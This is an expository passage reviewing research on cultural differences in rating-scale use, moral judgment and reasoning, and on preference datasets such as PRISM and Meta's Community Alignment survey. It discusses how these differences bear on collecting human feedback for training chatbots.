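Adding points to the scale is the simplest remedy. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) compared 1,965 undergraduates who used five-point scales with 1,714 MBA students who used seven-point scales, in the same 16 countries. With seven points, midpoint answers fell from 21.2% to 13.2% and endpoint answers from 28.2% to 23.2%, partly because there were more options to choose from. Differences between countries also shrank, by 69% for midpoint responding and 43% for extreme responding on the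 study's statistical measure, and by about 30% for agreeing and disagreeing. The two groups differed in age and work experience and answered partly different questions, so the number of points may not account for the whole change.

Ranking worked better than rating. The MBA students also read short management problems and ranked their top three of seven possible solutions to each. This format rules out response styles because everyone has to assign the same three ranks. When Harzing and colleagues grouped countries by their answers, the rankings matched the cultural regions found in earlier research more closely than the ratings did. The language of the questionnaire also affected the rankings less than the ratings. Countries still differed in the solutions they preferred, which is evidence that cultural variation is more than a by-product of rating scales.

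Standardising takes less work because it needs no new data, but it is only safe when each person has rated many different kinds of thing. People who rate chatbot answers often see different batches. Someone who happens to receive mostly poor answers will have a low average, and standardising would raise their accurate low scores as if the rater were harsh. For questionnaires, Smith and colleagues suggest including statements worded in opposite directions and estimating acquiescence as a separate factor in the statistical model, which reduces the risk of removing real opinions. They note that extreme responding is harder to model this way.

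Anchoring vignettes measure scale use by having everyone rate the same fictional cases. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) reanalysed their earlier data, in which 2,965 students had rated 30 short descriptions of people, from very careless to very conscientious. The descriptions differed only in translation and local names, so differences in the ratings came from the students rather than the people described. Students in Hong Kong used the end points least, followed by those in South Korea, Germany and Japan. Students in Changchun, in north-eastern China, used them most, so the least and most extreme samples came from the same country. The American students were near the middle, although Chen's team had found Americans the most extreme of their four groups.

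The correction hardly changed individuals' conscientiousness scores, and the original and corrected versions had a correlation of 0.98. It changed the ranking of the 22 samples much more, with a correlation of only 0.68 between the two versions. Hong Kong rose 11 places and Germany eight, while Malaysia and Changchun each fell seven. The puzzling negative correlation between conscientiousness and national income also weakened, from −0.71 to −0.33.

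Those changes do not prove that the corrected ranking is right. Mõttus and colleagues removed all variation in the self-ratings that correlated with extreme or neutral responding, and some of that variation may have reflected real differences in conscientiousness. It is difficult to tell with 22 samples.

A developer could adapt the method by having every rater score the same 20 or 30 answers, ranging from useless to excellent, before starting work. This would show whether a low score is unusual for the rater who gave it. The method depends on raters in different countries agreeing about the quality of the shared answers, which is more likely for arithmetic errors than for advice about marriage. If people in one country really find a blunt reply worse, a correction based on blunt replies would remove the difference the developer wanted to measure.

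### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Another approach is to remove raters whose scores seem unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings do not express a settled preference. On the PRISM project's slider from 1 to 100, one participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

For their main test, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer 150 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The example given for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about trafficking children. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's scores varied within a topic with how much random sets of that person's scores varied. This accounts for some people using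 a wider range of the scale than others.

The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Details in its appendix suggest a smaller effect. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of raters changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of these two percentages. The reported 13-point shift in average harm scores is the difference between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one would move the overall average by about half that amount.

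It is also unclear whether the filtered verdicts are better. Prompts within a topic range from innocent to dangerous, so a rater who scores a question about gun laws low and a request for smuggling advice high has good reason to give varied scores. A rater who scores every mention of guns high will look consistent, which could help explain why the "consistent" raters found more harm.

The study did not test whether culture predicted inconsistency, and all of the PluriHarms raters were based in the United States. Ghafouri's team found that race, age, education, politics and other traits explained little of the inconsistency, but this is not evidence about raters in other countries. They also acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect a failure of measurement invariance. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean comforting will both pass.

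Filtering an international pool of raters with a fixed cut-off could introduce a cultural bias. Ghafouri's team used such a cut-off in a separate analysis, counting two scores for similar prompts as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. A rater who uses the whole 100-point scale and whose two scores typically differ by 25 points would fail this check, while one who stays between 40 and 60 and whose scores typically differ by five would pass. Both are equally unreliable, because their scores differ by a quarter of the range they use, so countries where people use the ends of the scale would lose more of their raters.

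## Experiments on reasoning and moral judgment across cultures

Raters who use a scale the same way can still reason differently about what they are rating. Psychologists have compared what people in different societies notice, how they handle disagreement and when they blame someone. Few of these experiments involved AI, so their implications for raters choosing between two chatbot answers are mostly predictions.

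### Attention to background

In *Culture and Systems of Thought*, Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) proposed that East Asians think more holistically and Westerners more analytically. In their theory, holistic thinkers attend to the whole scene and look for causes in the situation, while analytic thinkers focus on the main object, sort it into a category and apply rules to it. For example, a holistic thinker might say a student failed an exam because her family had recently moved, while an analytic thinker might say she was lazy. Nisbett and colleagues speculated that the difference comes from how societies are organised.

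The best-known evidence is an experiment by Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett, published in 2001. Students in Japan and the United States watched short animated underwater scenes, in which large, bright fish swam among smaller animals, plants and rocks, and then described what they had seen. Both groups mentioned the large fish about equally often, but the Japanese students made over 60% more references to the background. In a later memory test, a new background made the Japanese students worse at recognising an animal but made little difference to the Americans. The caption in Macmillan's *Sample scene viewed differently by Japanese and American students* contrasts Americans who remembered the fish with Japanese students who remembered the whole scene, which leaves out how much the groups had in common.

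Suppose a user asks why a friend has stopped replying to messages. One answer discusses the friend's character, and the other describes possible pressures at work and at home. The theory predicts that Japanese raters would choose the second answer more often than American raters. No study appears to have tested this, and the prediction may not hold, because judging advice is a very different task from noticing the plants behind a fish.

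Later experiments make the prediction less certain. In 2009, a team that included Keith Rayner recorded Chinese and American participants' eye movements as they looked at photographs. Both groups looked longer at the main object than at the background, and a new background reduced their memory for the object equally. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014) used the underwater scenes again with Japanese and European Canadian participants. The two groups attended to the moving objects similarly when they only watched, but differently when they had to make a story from what they saw. If raters behave similarly, cultural differences might be larger in their written explanations than in their choices.

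Language is another possible cause. In *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall*, Tajima and Duffield (2010) suggested that Japanese grammar, rather than East Asian culture in general, leads people to attend to the background. They pointed to differences between Japanese and Chinese speakers, which a shared culture cannot easily explain.

A real average difference between two countries may still be a poor guide to how a particular person thinks. In 2010, Jinkyung Na and colleagues, including Nisbett, gave people ten tests of holistic and analytic thinking. The tests distinguished groups, but a person who scored as holistic on one was hardly more likely to do so on another. A company therefore could not use one such test to sort raters into holistic and analytic thinkers.

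### Tolerance of contradiction

The theory also describes how people respond when two claims conflict. In 1999, Peng and Nisbett argued in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* that Chinese people tend to look for some truth on both sides, while Americans tend to decide which side is right.

Their main test of this used 102 students at the University of Michigan and 136 at Beijing University. The materials were short descriptions of research findings, with a pair of findings on each of five topics. In one pair, the first finding linked smoking to being thin and the second suggested otherwise. Some students read only one finding from each pair, and others read both. They rated how much they believed each finding they read, from 1 to 9. The two nationalities agreed about which finding in each pair was more plausible.

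After reading both findings, Americans believed the more plausible one even more strongly, and their belief in the less plausible one did not change. Chinese students believed the more plausible finding less and the less plausible one more. If the conditions had equal numbers of students, the reported statistics imply shifts of about half a standard deviation. Peng and Nisbett consider both patterns mistaken, since evidence for one finding should not strengthen belief in its rival.

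In another of the studies, researchers asked 66 science graduate students in Michigan to explain and resolve a conflict over values between mothers and daughters. They counted a response as dialectical if it addressed both sides and sought a compromise. 72% of Chinese responses and 26% of American ones were dialectical. The same students also compared logical arguments with arguments that stressed context. On a scale from 0 to 4, the Chinese students' preference for arguments that stressed context averaged 2.22 and the Americans' 1.56, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The two groups overlapped enough that a randomly chosen Chinese student would have a stronger preference for such arguments than a randomly chosen American student only about two times in three.

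A rater comparing an answer that takes a side with one that suggests a compromise faces a similar choice. If 72% of Chinese raters and 26% of American raters chose the compromise, pooling equal numbers of each would put its share at 49% and hide both groups' preferences. But the students wrote their own responses, and they might not have preferred the same kind of response from a chatbot.

The evidence on whether these results replicate is mixed. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), a review that Peng co-wrote, concludes that substantial research has replicated and extended the central finding. *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015) retested two of the original experiments, added a new one, and found that Eastern and Western participants behaved similarly overall. The original differences are therefore a reason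 to compare raters' choices between one-sided and balanced answers, but a poor basis for predicting how Chinese raters will choose.

### Intentions and blame

Many psychologists assumed that people everywhere blame someone less for an accident than for a deliberate act, as people in Europe and North America usually do. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies, such as the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

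Participants heard stories about someone who hit a person, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. The versions differed in whether the character acted deliberately or by accident, or in whether the character had a motive or a reason not to do it. Participants then judged how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what it would do to the character's reputation.

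Overall, intent or motive multiplied the odds of a judgment one step harsher on a five-point scale by about 5. The figure was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. The overall figure also varied between societies, and the researchers' statistical model implies a range of about 3 to 8 for two thirds of them. The largest effects were in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Intent had no significant overall effect among the Himba or in Yasawa, Fiji. Anthropologists have reported that people in that part of the Pacific discourage speculation about others' reasons in some situations.

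The societies agreed more about some excuses. Nearly all largely excused hitting someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket needed to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles treated insanity and honest mistakes as good excuses, but people in Yasawa did not. No society excused a person for sincerely believing that the act was right.

Individuals within a society also differed in how severely they judged. In the stories about intent, the variance between individuals was about three quarters of the variance between societies. In the stories about excuses, it was more than four times the variance between societies. A rater's society may therefore be a weak predictor of how harshly they will judge an answer.

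Suppose a user has accidentally broken a neighbour's ladder. One chatbot answer reassures the user that it was an accident, and the other recommends replacing the ladder. Raters in Los Angeles might choose the reassuring answer more often than raters in Yasawa. This prediction is untested, since the study measured how people judge blame, not how they judge advice. The study also averaged 32 participants per society, too few to estimate any one society's views precisely.

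Anthropologists have also warned against concluding that some peoples ignore intentions. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people in Madagascar expect incest to bring disaster even when the couple did not know they were related. Yet the same people distinguish deliberate from accidental wrongs in other cases, and they understand the distinction in cases of incest too. Barrett and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe argue in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) that how much intentions matter depends on the situation as well as the culture. Raters who give intent little weight in a question about incest might give it a lot in a question about a broken ladder.

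### Self-driving cars and runaway trolleys

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018), the largest study of moral judgment, used a format much like a preference pair. Visitors to a website saw two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash involving a self-driving car and clicked on the one they preferred. The outcomes varied in nine factors, including the number, age and sex of the people at risk and whether they were crossing the road legally. The website collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

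Visitors strongly preferred saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's, so visitors spared the young in about three of every four direct choices between the two.

Awad's team then grouped 130 countries by their preferences. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries influenced by France. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its moral preferences tended to differ, with a rank correlation of 0.49.

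These clusters can make disagreement look larger than it is. The researchers standardised each preference across countries before grouping the countries, so a small difference in percentage points could count as much as a large one. Most of the differences they describe are in the strength of a preference, not its direction. Age, education, sex, income, politics and religion each had only small effects (below 0.1 on the study's measure) among the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves, and none reversed a preference. But people of the same age, sex and income can disagree, so these effects do not measure how much individuals within a country vary.

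The visitors also chose to take part, and only about 27% of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not represent each country's population and probably leans toward people who are online and interested in technology. The large number of decisions makes the estimates precise for these visitors but does not correct for self-selection.

Limiting people to two outcomes also influenced the result. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added the option of having the car treat everyone equally, and most participants chose it over saving people according to their age, sex or status. Raters comparing chatbot answers have the same problem when the answer they would have liked best is not among the candidates.

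In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in 45 countries, which they divided into the same three clusters. In the best-known trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it towards fewer people. Most people find diverting the trolley more acceptable than pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. The team tested whether people judged killing someone less acceptable when it involved physical force, and repeated the test with a story about a speedboat. The table gives the size of the effect in standard deviations.

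| Cluster | Trolley story | Speedboat story |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Western | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Participants in every cluster judged killing less acceptable when it involved force. The effect was largest in either the Eastern or the Southern cluster, depending on the story, so the differences between clusters may have as much to do with the stories as with culture.

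In the Western cluster, force mattered more when the victim's death was the means of saving the others. The evidence was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters. The team had planned for 1,800 participants per cluster, but the trolley version of this test had only 323 in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern one. The planned tests of whether people in collectivist countries responded differently were also inconclusive.

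Bago and colleagues excluded 81% of their 27,502 participants from the main analysis, mostly because those participants already knew about trolley problems. Including everyone did not change the basic result about force. The dilemmas confused 19% of people in the Eastern cluster and 9% in the Western cluster. The researchers suggest that stories written for Americans may have been harder to follow elsewhere. Screening raters with American examples could likewise exclude people because they find the examples hard to follow.

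Given the finding about force, raters in all three clusters should be especially reluctant to choose an answer that recommends direct physical harm, even for a greater good. Nobody has tested this with chatbot answers, and few users ask about situations like the footbridge dilemma. The study also did not include small-scale societies. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save more in a farming population in Nicaragua, so overall willingness to accept such sacrifices may vary more than the results from the 45 countries suggest.

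### Moral rules that societies share

Experiments designed to find differences can make societies seem to have little moral common ground. In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for shared rules in anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. They searched for passages about seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting others' property.

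In 961 of the 962 passages that made clear whether people considered the behaviour good or bad, they considered it good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could be admirable because it showed a person's strength. Most of the seven rules appeared in most of the societies, and they appeared in every region of the world.

Each of the 961 passages is an anthropologist's account of a community and may leave out disagreement among its members, so the passages do not show that 99.9% of people agree. The method also does not measure how much people value each rule. Two societies can both approve of helping relatives and of fairness and still disagree about whether a manager should hire a cousin.

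This gives a fairly specific but untested prediction about raters from different countries. They should mostly agree when one answer advises a user to repay a friend's loan and the other suggests keeping the money. They should disagree more when the choice is between lending money to a brother and paying a supplier on time. A dataset full of easy moral questions could therefore show high agreement between countries because it leaves out the conflicts they disagree about.

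Societies may also share a tendency to judge events differently depending on where they happen. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people generally condemned a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of it. If raters in Manila and California judge the same story about a dishonest landlord in Los Angeles, the raters in Manila might be more lenient because the landlord is far away. If the story is set in Manila, the raters in California might be more lenient instead. Developers could test this by changing only the story's location.

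### Judging in a second language

Moral judgments can also change with the language of the question. In 2014, Albert Costa and colleagues gave trolley dilemmas to 725 people, either Spanish speakers who had learned English or English speakers who had learned Spanish. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read the dilemmas in their native language or the foreign one.

Among people answering in their native language, 18% were willing to push the man off the footbridge, compared with 44% of those answering in a foreign language. For diverting the trolley with a switch, the figures were 81% and 80%. The researchers assigned the languages at random, so the difference on the footbridge is good evidence that language affected the judgments. Each person answered in only one language, so the researchers did not observe anyone changing their mind.

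A foreign language may make the thought of pushing someone less upsetting, or may remind people of fewer of the rules they learned as children. Careless or confused answers are a less likely explanation, because they should also have moved the 81% for the switch closer to 50%. Meta-analyses published in 2021 and 2022 found a foreign-language effect across many experiments, but the average effect was much smaller than Costa's footbridge result.

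The effect matters for chatbots because many raters who judge English answers speak English as a second language. Suppose a preference pair worked like the footbridge dilemma, with one answer recommending the push and the other advising against it. The Bradley-Terry formula would give a reward gap of 1.52 against the push for raters using their native language, but only 0.24 for raters using a foreign language. A company that compared Americans with Filipinos who rated in English might then mistake an effect of language for a difference in values.

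That example uses an unusually large effect and an extreme dilemma. We don't know whether the effect extends to ordinary questions about family, money or politeness. A developer could test this by randomly assigning bilingual raters to judge the same pairs in either their first or second language.

### What people want from AI

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China about AI. Each participant read about an imagined future system, such as one that manages a home or helps people learn, and rated how important it was for people to control the system and to feel connected to it. Participants also made nine choices about what an ideal system would be like, such as whether it would have feelings. The researchers scored these choices from 1 to 2, with higher scores for systems that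 have more influence of their own.

| | European American | African American | Chinese | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for AI with influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

Among the Chinese participants, 82% said that an ideal AI system would have feelings and emotions, compared with 44% of the African Americans and 24% of the European Americans. Chinese participants gave higher ratings for connection but lower ones for control, so a general habit of agreeing cannot explain the first two rows of the table.

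Even so, most of the variance was between people in the same group (95% for the importance of control and 83% for connection). A randomly chosen Chinese participant would value connection more than a randomly chosen European American participant about 79% of the time. The results for African Americans show that "American" is too broad a category for some of these preferences.

The survey suggests that Chinese raters would be more likely than European American raters to choose a reply that expresses feelings over one that only gives information, but Ge and colleagues did not test this. They note that their participants imagined general AI systems instead of using real ones, and that stated preferences may not predict how people behave. The groups also differed in age, sex and income, although the results held when the researchers adjusted for these differences.

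Later research partly supports the prediction. *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) reports two surveys of 1,659 people in total, which also asked about hypothetical conversations. In Canada, students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot, relative to talking to a person, more than students with a European background did. Among the East Asian students, those born outside Canada were more positive than those born there, according to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. Chinese and Japanese adults were also more positive than American adults.

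In the first study in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, then rated how human it seemed on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The gap is a little under 0.6 standard deviations, and part of it could come from differences in how people in these countries use rating scales. The Japanese and South Korean participants were in the same group as the Americans and Germans, so the gap does not follow the usual division between East and West.

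The second study included 2,400 people in six countries and varied the chatbot's design. The most humanlike version had a name, used informal language and emojis, varied its response speed and was warmer towards the user. This design raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.39 points on average. In separate analyses by country, the increase was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Trust did not rise everywhere, and the researchers conclude that a design that increases trust or engagement in one country may reduce it in another.

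The surveys of imagined AI suggest that, given a warm reply and a plain one, Japanese raters would like the warm one more than American raters would. The live experiment gives little reason to expect this. People who see a chatbot as human may not prefer its answers, and each participant in the live experiment talked to only one version of the chatbot, so none of them chose between a warm and a plain answer to the same question.

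## Preference datasets that record where the raters come from

Some datasets record each rater's country alongside their judgments of real chatbot answers, so researchers can check what surveys about hypothetical AI could only suggest. Such data can support three findings that are easy to confuse: that countries differ on average, that people within a country differ from each other, and that a rater's country helps predict which answer they will choose.

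Suppose 60% of raters in one country and 52% in another prefer the warmer of two replies. Although the national averages differ, the best guess for any rater in either country is "warmer", so knowing the rater's country would not improve the guess. With equal numbers of raters from each country, that guess would be right 56% of the time.

### Early datasets on safety and offensiveness

In the earliest of these datasets, raters judged the safety or offensiveness of one text at a time instead of choosing between answers. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), Google hired workers in India and the United States to judge 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Forty workers answered 24 safety questions about the last reply in each conversation.

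In about a quarter of the conversations, the workers split almost evenly, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. Developers usually collect only three to five ratings per item, so the majority verdict on these conversations would depend heavily on which workers rated them.

On average, two American workers disagreed on about one of the 24 questions, and two Indian workers on about 2.3. This does not mean that the Americans judged better, since two people who call everything safe agree perfectly. Disagreement also varied widely among the Indian workers. Men from one of the two hiring platforms differed from each other on about 4.4 questions, and women from the other platform on about 1.6. Only 12 of the Indian workers came from the first platform, so a few unusual people could account for much of the gap.

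Google repeated the exercise four months later, and 19 workers took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times, at least 13% of the answers that person could have given twice. Some of the apparent disagreement between countries will be individual workers' inconsistency.

These ratings appear to be the larger part of DICES, a public dataset that Google released later that year. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on the smaller part, in which 104 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. The majority disagreed with Google's own safety experts on 34% of conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert had called the reply unsafe and the majority had called it safe. A related analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), found that younger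 raters were more likely to call conversations unsafe, while race and ethnicity mattered only in combination with other factors, such as gender. A company can therefore get quite different safety labels from different raters in the same country.

D3CODE extended the comparison to 4,309 people in 21 countries, which Google's researchers grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 35 English social media comments from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) found that average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The averages ranged from 1.19 in the Arab countries to 0.80 in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere", the study's name for China and culturally related countries. That gap is less than a third of a standard deviation, but with so many ratings even a small difference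 is statistically significant.

Giving half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the regional differences only slightly, and they remained after adjustments for age, gender and social status. Some of the differences may still reflect how people in each region use a five-point scale.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) also measured how much raters agreed, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between each region and the others. Raters were therefore only slightly more likely to agree with people from their own region than with people from elsewhere, and in the Sinosphere they were no more likely to. A region might have only three raters for a given comment, so one person could reverse its majority verdict. An apparent disagreement between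 two regions over a single comment is weak evidence of a cultural difference.

Participants could also say that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, since it seems unlikely that Americans, Australians and Britons found English comments harder to understand. If so, some raters elsewhere were scoring comments they had not understood.

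### PRISM

PRISM is a dataset of ratings that people gave to chatbots' answers during live conversations. Researchers led by the University of Oxford recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through the website Prolific in late 2023. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers drew separate samples from the United States and the United Kingdom to match each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity, and spread the remaining recruitment across other regions.

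Each participant was asked to start six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the first message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100, and then continued with the model they rated highest. The models had instructions to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length would influence the ratings less.

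Before the conversations, participants rated how important different qualities were in a chatbot. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. These ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring one answer over another. A developer who surveys people about abstract principles may therefore reach different conclusions from one who observes their choices.

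The first of three case studies in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* examines whether different people raise different topics. The researchers sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested how well each participant's background predicted the topic. About 11% of the associations were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people born in any other region.

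But people of different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. For example, seven religious participants and seven who were not religious sent nearly identical messages asking whether God exists. Participants still preferred different answers when their questions were the same, so differences in topic do not explain all the disagreement.

In the second case study, the ranking of the 21 models depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. Relative to the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places in Africa. Some of this movement could be chance, because the ranking was unstable even without a change of region. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, support was spread fairly evenly across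 the ten best models.

The subject of the conversation also affected how the models ranked. Zephyr, an open model, did well on controversial topics and poorly in unguided conversations, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Participants gave lower scores to refusals and higher scores to longer answers. These and other style features explained only 6% of the variance in scores, a figure that does not include any effect of country.

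The third case study simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. The researchers drew groups of 10 to 100 people, found each group's favourite model, and calculated how satisfied the wider population would be with it. Larger groups tended to make better choices, and groups of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Average satisfaction across the whole population was higher when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative group did, but non-white Americans were worse off.

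Even the most popular model in the American sample would be the favourite only 45% of the time when shown alongside three others, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers ran this analysis separately for the United States and the United Kingdom, so PRISM's clearest evidence that the choice of raters matters is about groups within a country. It would apply even to a company with users in only one country.

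PRISM has further limits as a test of national differences. All participants were online workers and took part in English. Because they wrote their own messages, participants from different countries rarely judged the same answers. A model might do badly in one region because people there dislike its style or because they ask about subjects it handles poorly. The researchers balanced the types of conversation in their ranking, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

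### The Community Alignment survey

Meta's Community Alignment project gave people in different countries the same questions and answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 15,000 adults, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four answers to each. Professional translators put the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, though about half the Indian participants read it in English.

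Most of the answers varied along two axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance. Each request had four answers, of which two represented opposite ends of an axis, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama 3.3.

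The researchers gave a choice 1 point if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, then averaged each person's points on each axis. The distributions looked very similar in all five countries, with people's averages clustered around the middle but spread widely in every direction. The two axes separate countries in the World Values Survey, but they did not explain differences between countries in this one. Zhang's team suggest this may be because people were choosing between responses to everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing advice, while the World Values Survey asks about subjects such as God and abortion.

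The spread within countries probably exaggerates how much people's values differ. The main analysis left out every choice of the ordinary Llama reply, which Americans chose 61% of the time. If the two axes had equal numbers of requests, a typical American's average on each would depend on about three choices. Someone who picked at random three times would have a 30% chance of an average below 0.2 or above 0.8, which would make them appear to have firm values.

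Zhang's team then had 21 language models answer the same requests in their own words. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was more traditional or more secular than the balanced one, and whether it was more survival-oriented or more self-expressive. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models leaned secular-rational and self-expressive on average. The averages varied somewhat more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

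The models' English answers matched the preferences of 41% of people. To get this figure, the researchers took the lowest model average on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The result shows that, when people chose one of the three specially written answers, many chose values that the models rarely express unprompted. It does not mean that the other 59% dislike what chatbots write, because the calculation excludes choices of the ordinary Llama reply, which was by far the most popular option in the American sample.

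### Why ordinary sampling hides preferences

To make a set of candidate answers, developers normally ask one or more models the same question several times. The answers differ because models choose each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, but they may all express the same values. For example, four answers to someone struggling with a loss might all recommend time, rest and talking to friends in slightly different words. A religious rater who would have liked a mention of faith must then choose on some other basis, such as tone. That choice looks like a secular rater's, and no later analysis can recover the difference.

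Zhang's team found that, averaged across models, a set of four sampled answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. If every request were equally likely to produce a traditional answer, 15% would mean that about 4% of single answers were traditional, and a developer would need about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including one. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because it varies the wording more than the values.

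Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely to appear in the same set. They did this by asking a single model to write four answers together that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and with a survival-oriented answer to 53%. The instructions named neither kind of value, so the models were evidently able to write such answers but usually didn't.

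To test whether this affects what a model can learn, the researchers built three versions of a training set from PRISM's opening messages. The first used ordinary samples from one Llama model, the second used PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third used deliberately diverse answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always prefers one kind of value. The table shows how often the smaller of two Llama models expressed that value more strongly after direct preference optimization than before. A result of 50% means no change.

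| Value to learn | One model, ordinary samples | 21 models, original PRISM answers | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using 21 models helped much less than asking one model for varied answers. The diverse answers also worked better for secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models' answers already tended to reflect. Training depends on the contrast between the preferred answer and the rejected ones, and two secular answers differ little in how secular they are. Across four methods, two model sizes and four values, the diverse set gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons. In the exception, the researchers showed the smaller model ten examples of survival-oriented choices but did not train it.

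In this experiment, GPT-4o rather than people picked the preferred answers, and it also scored the results. That is a reasonable way to test whether a model can learn a preference from a candidate set, but it does not show how many people hold the preference.

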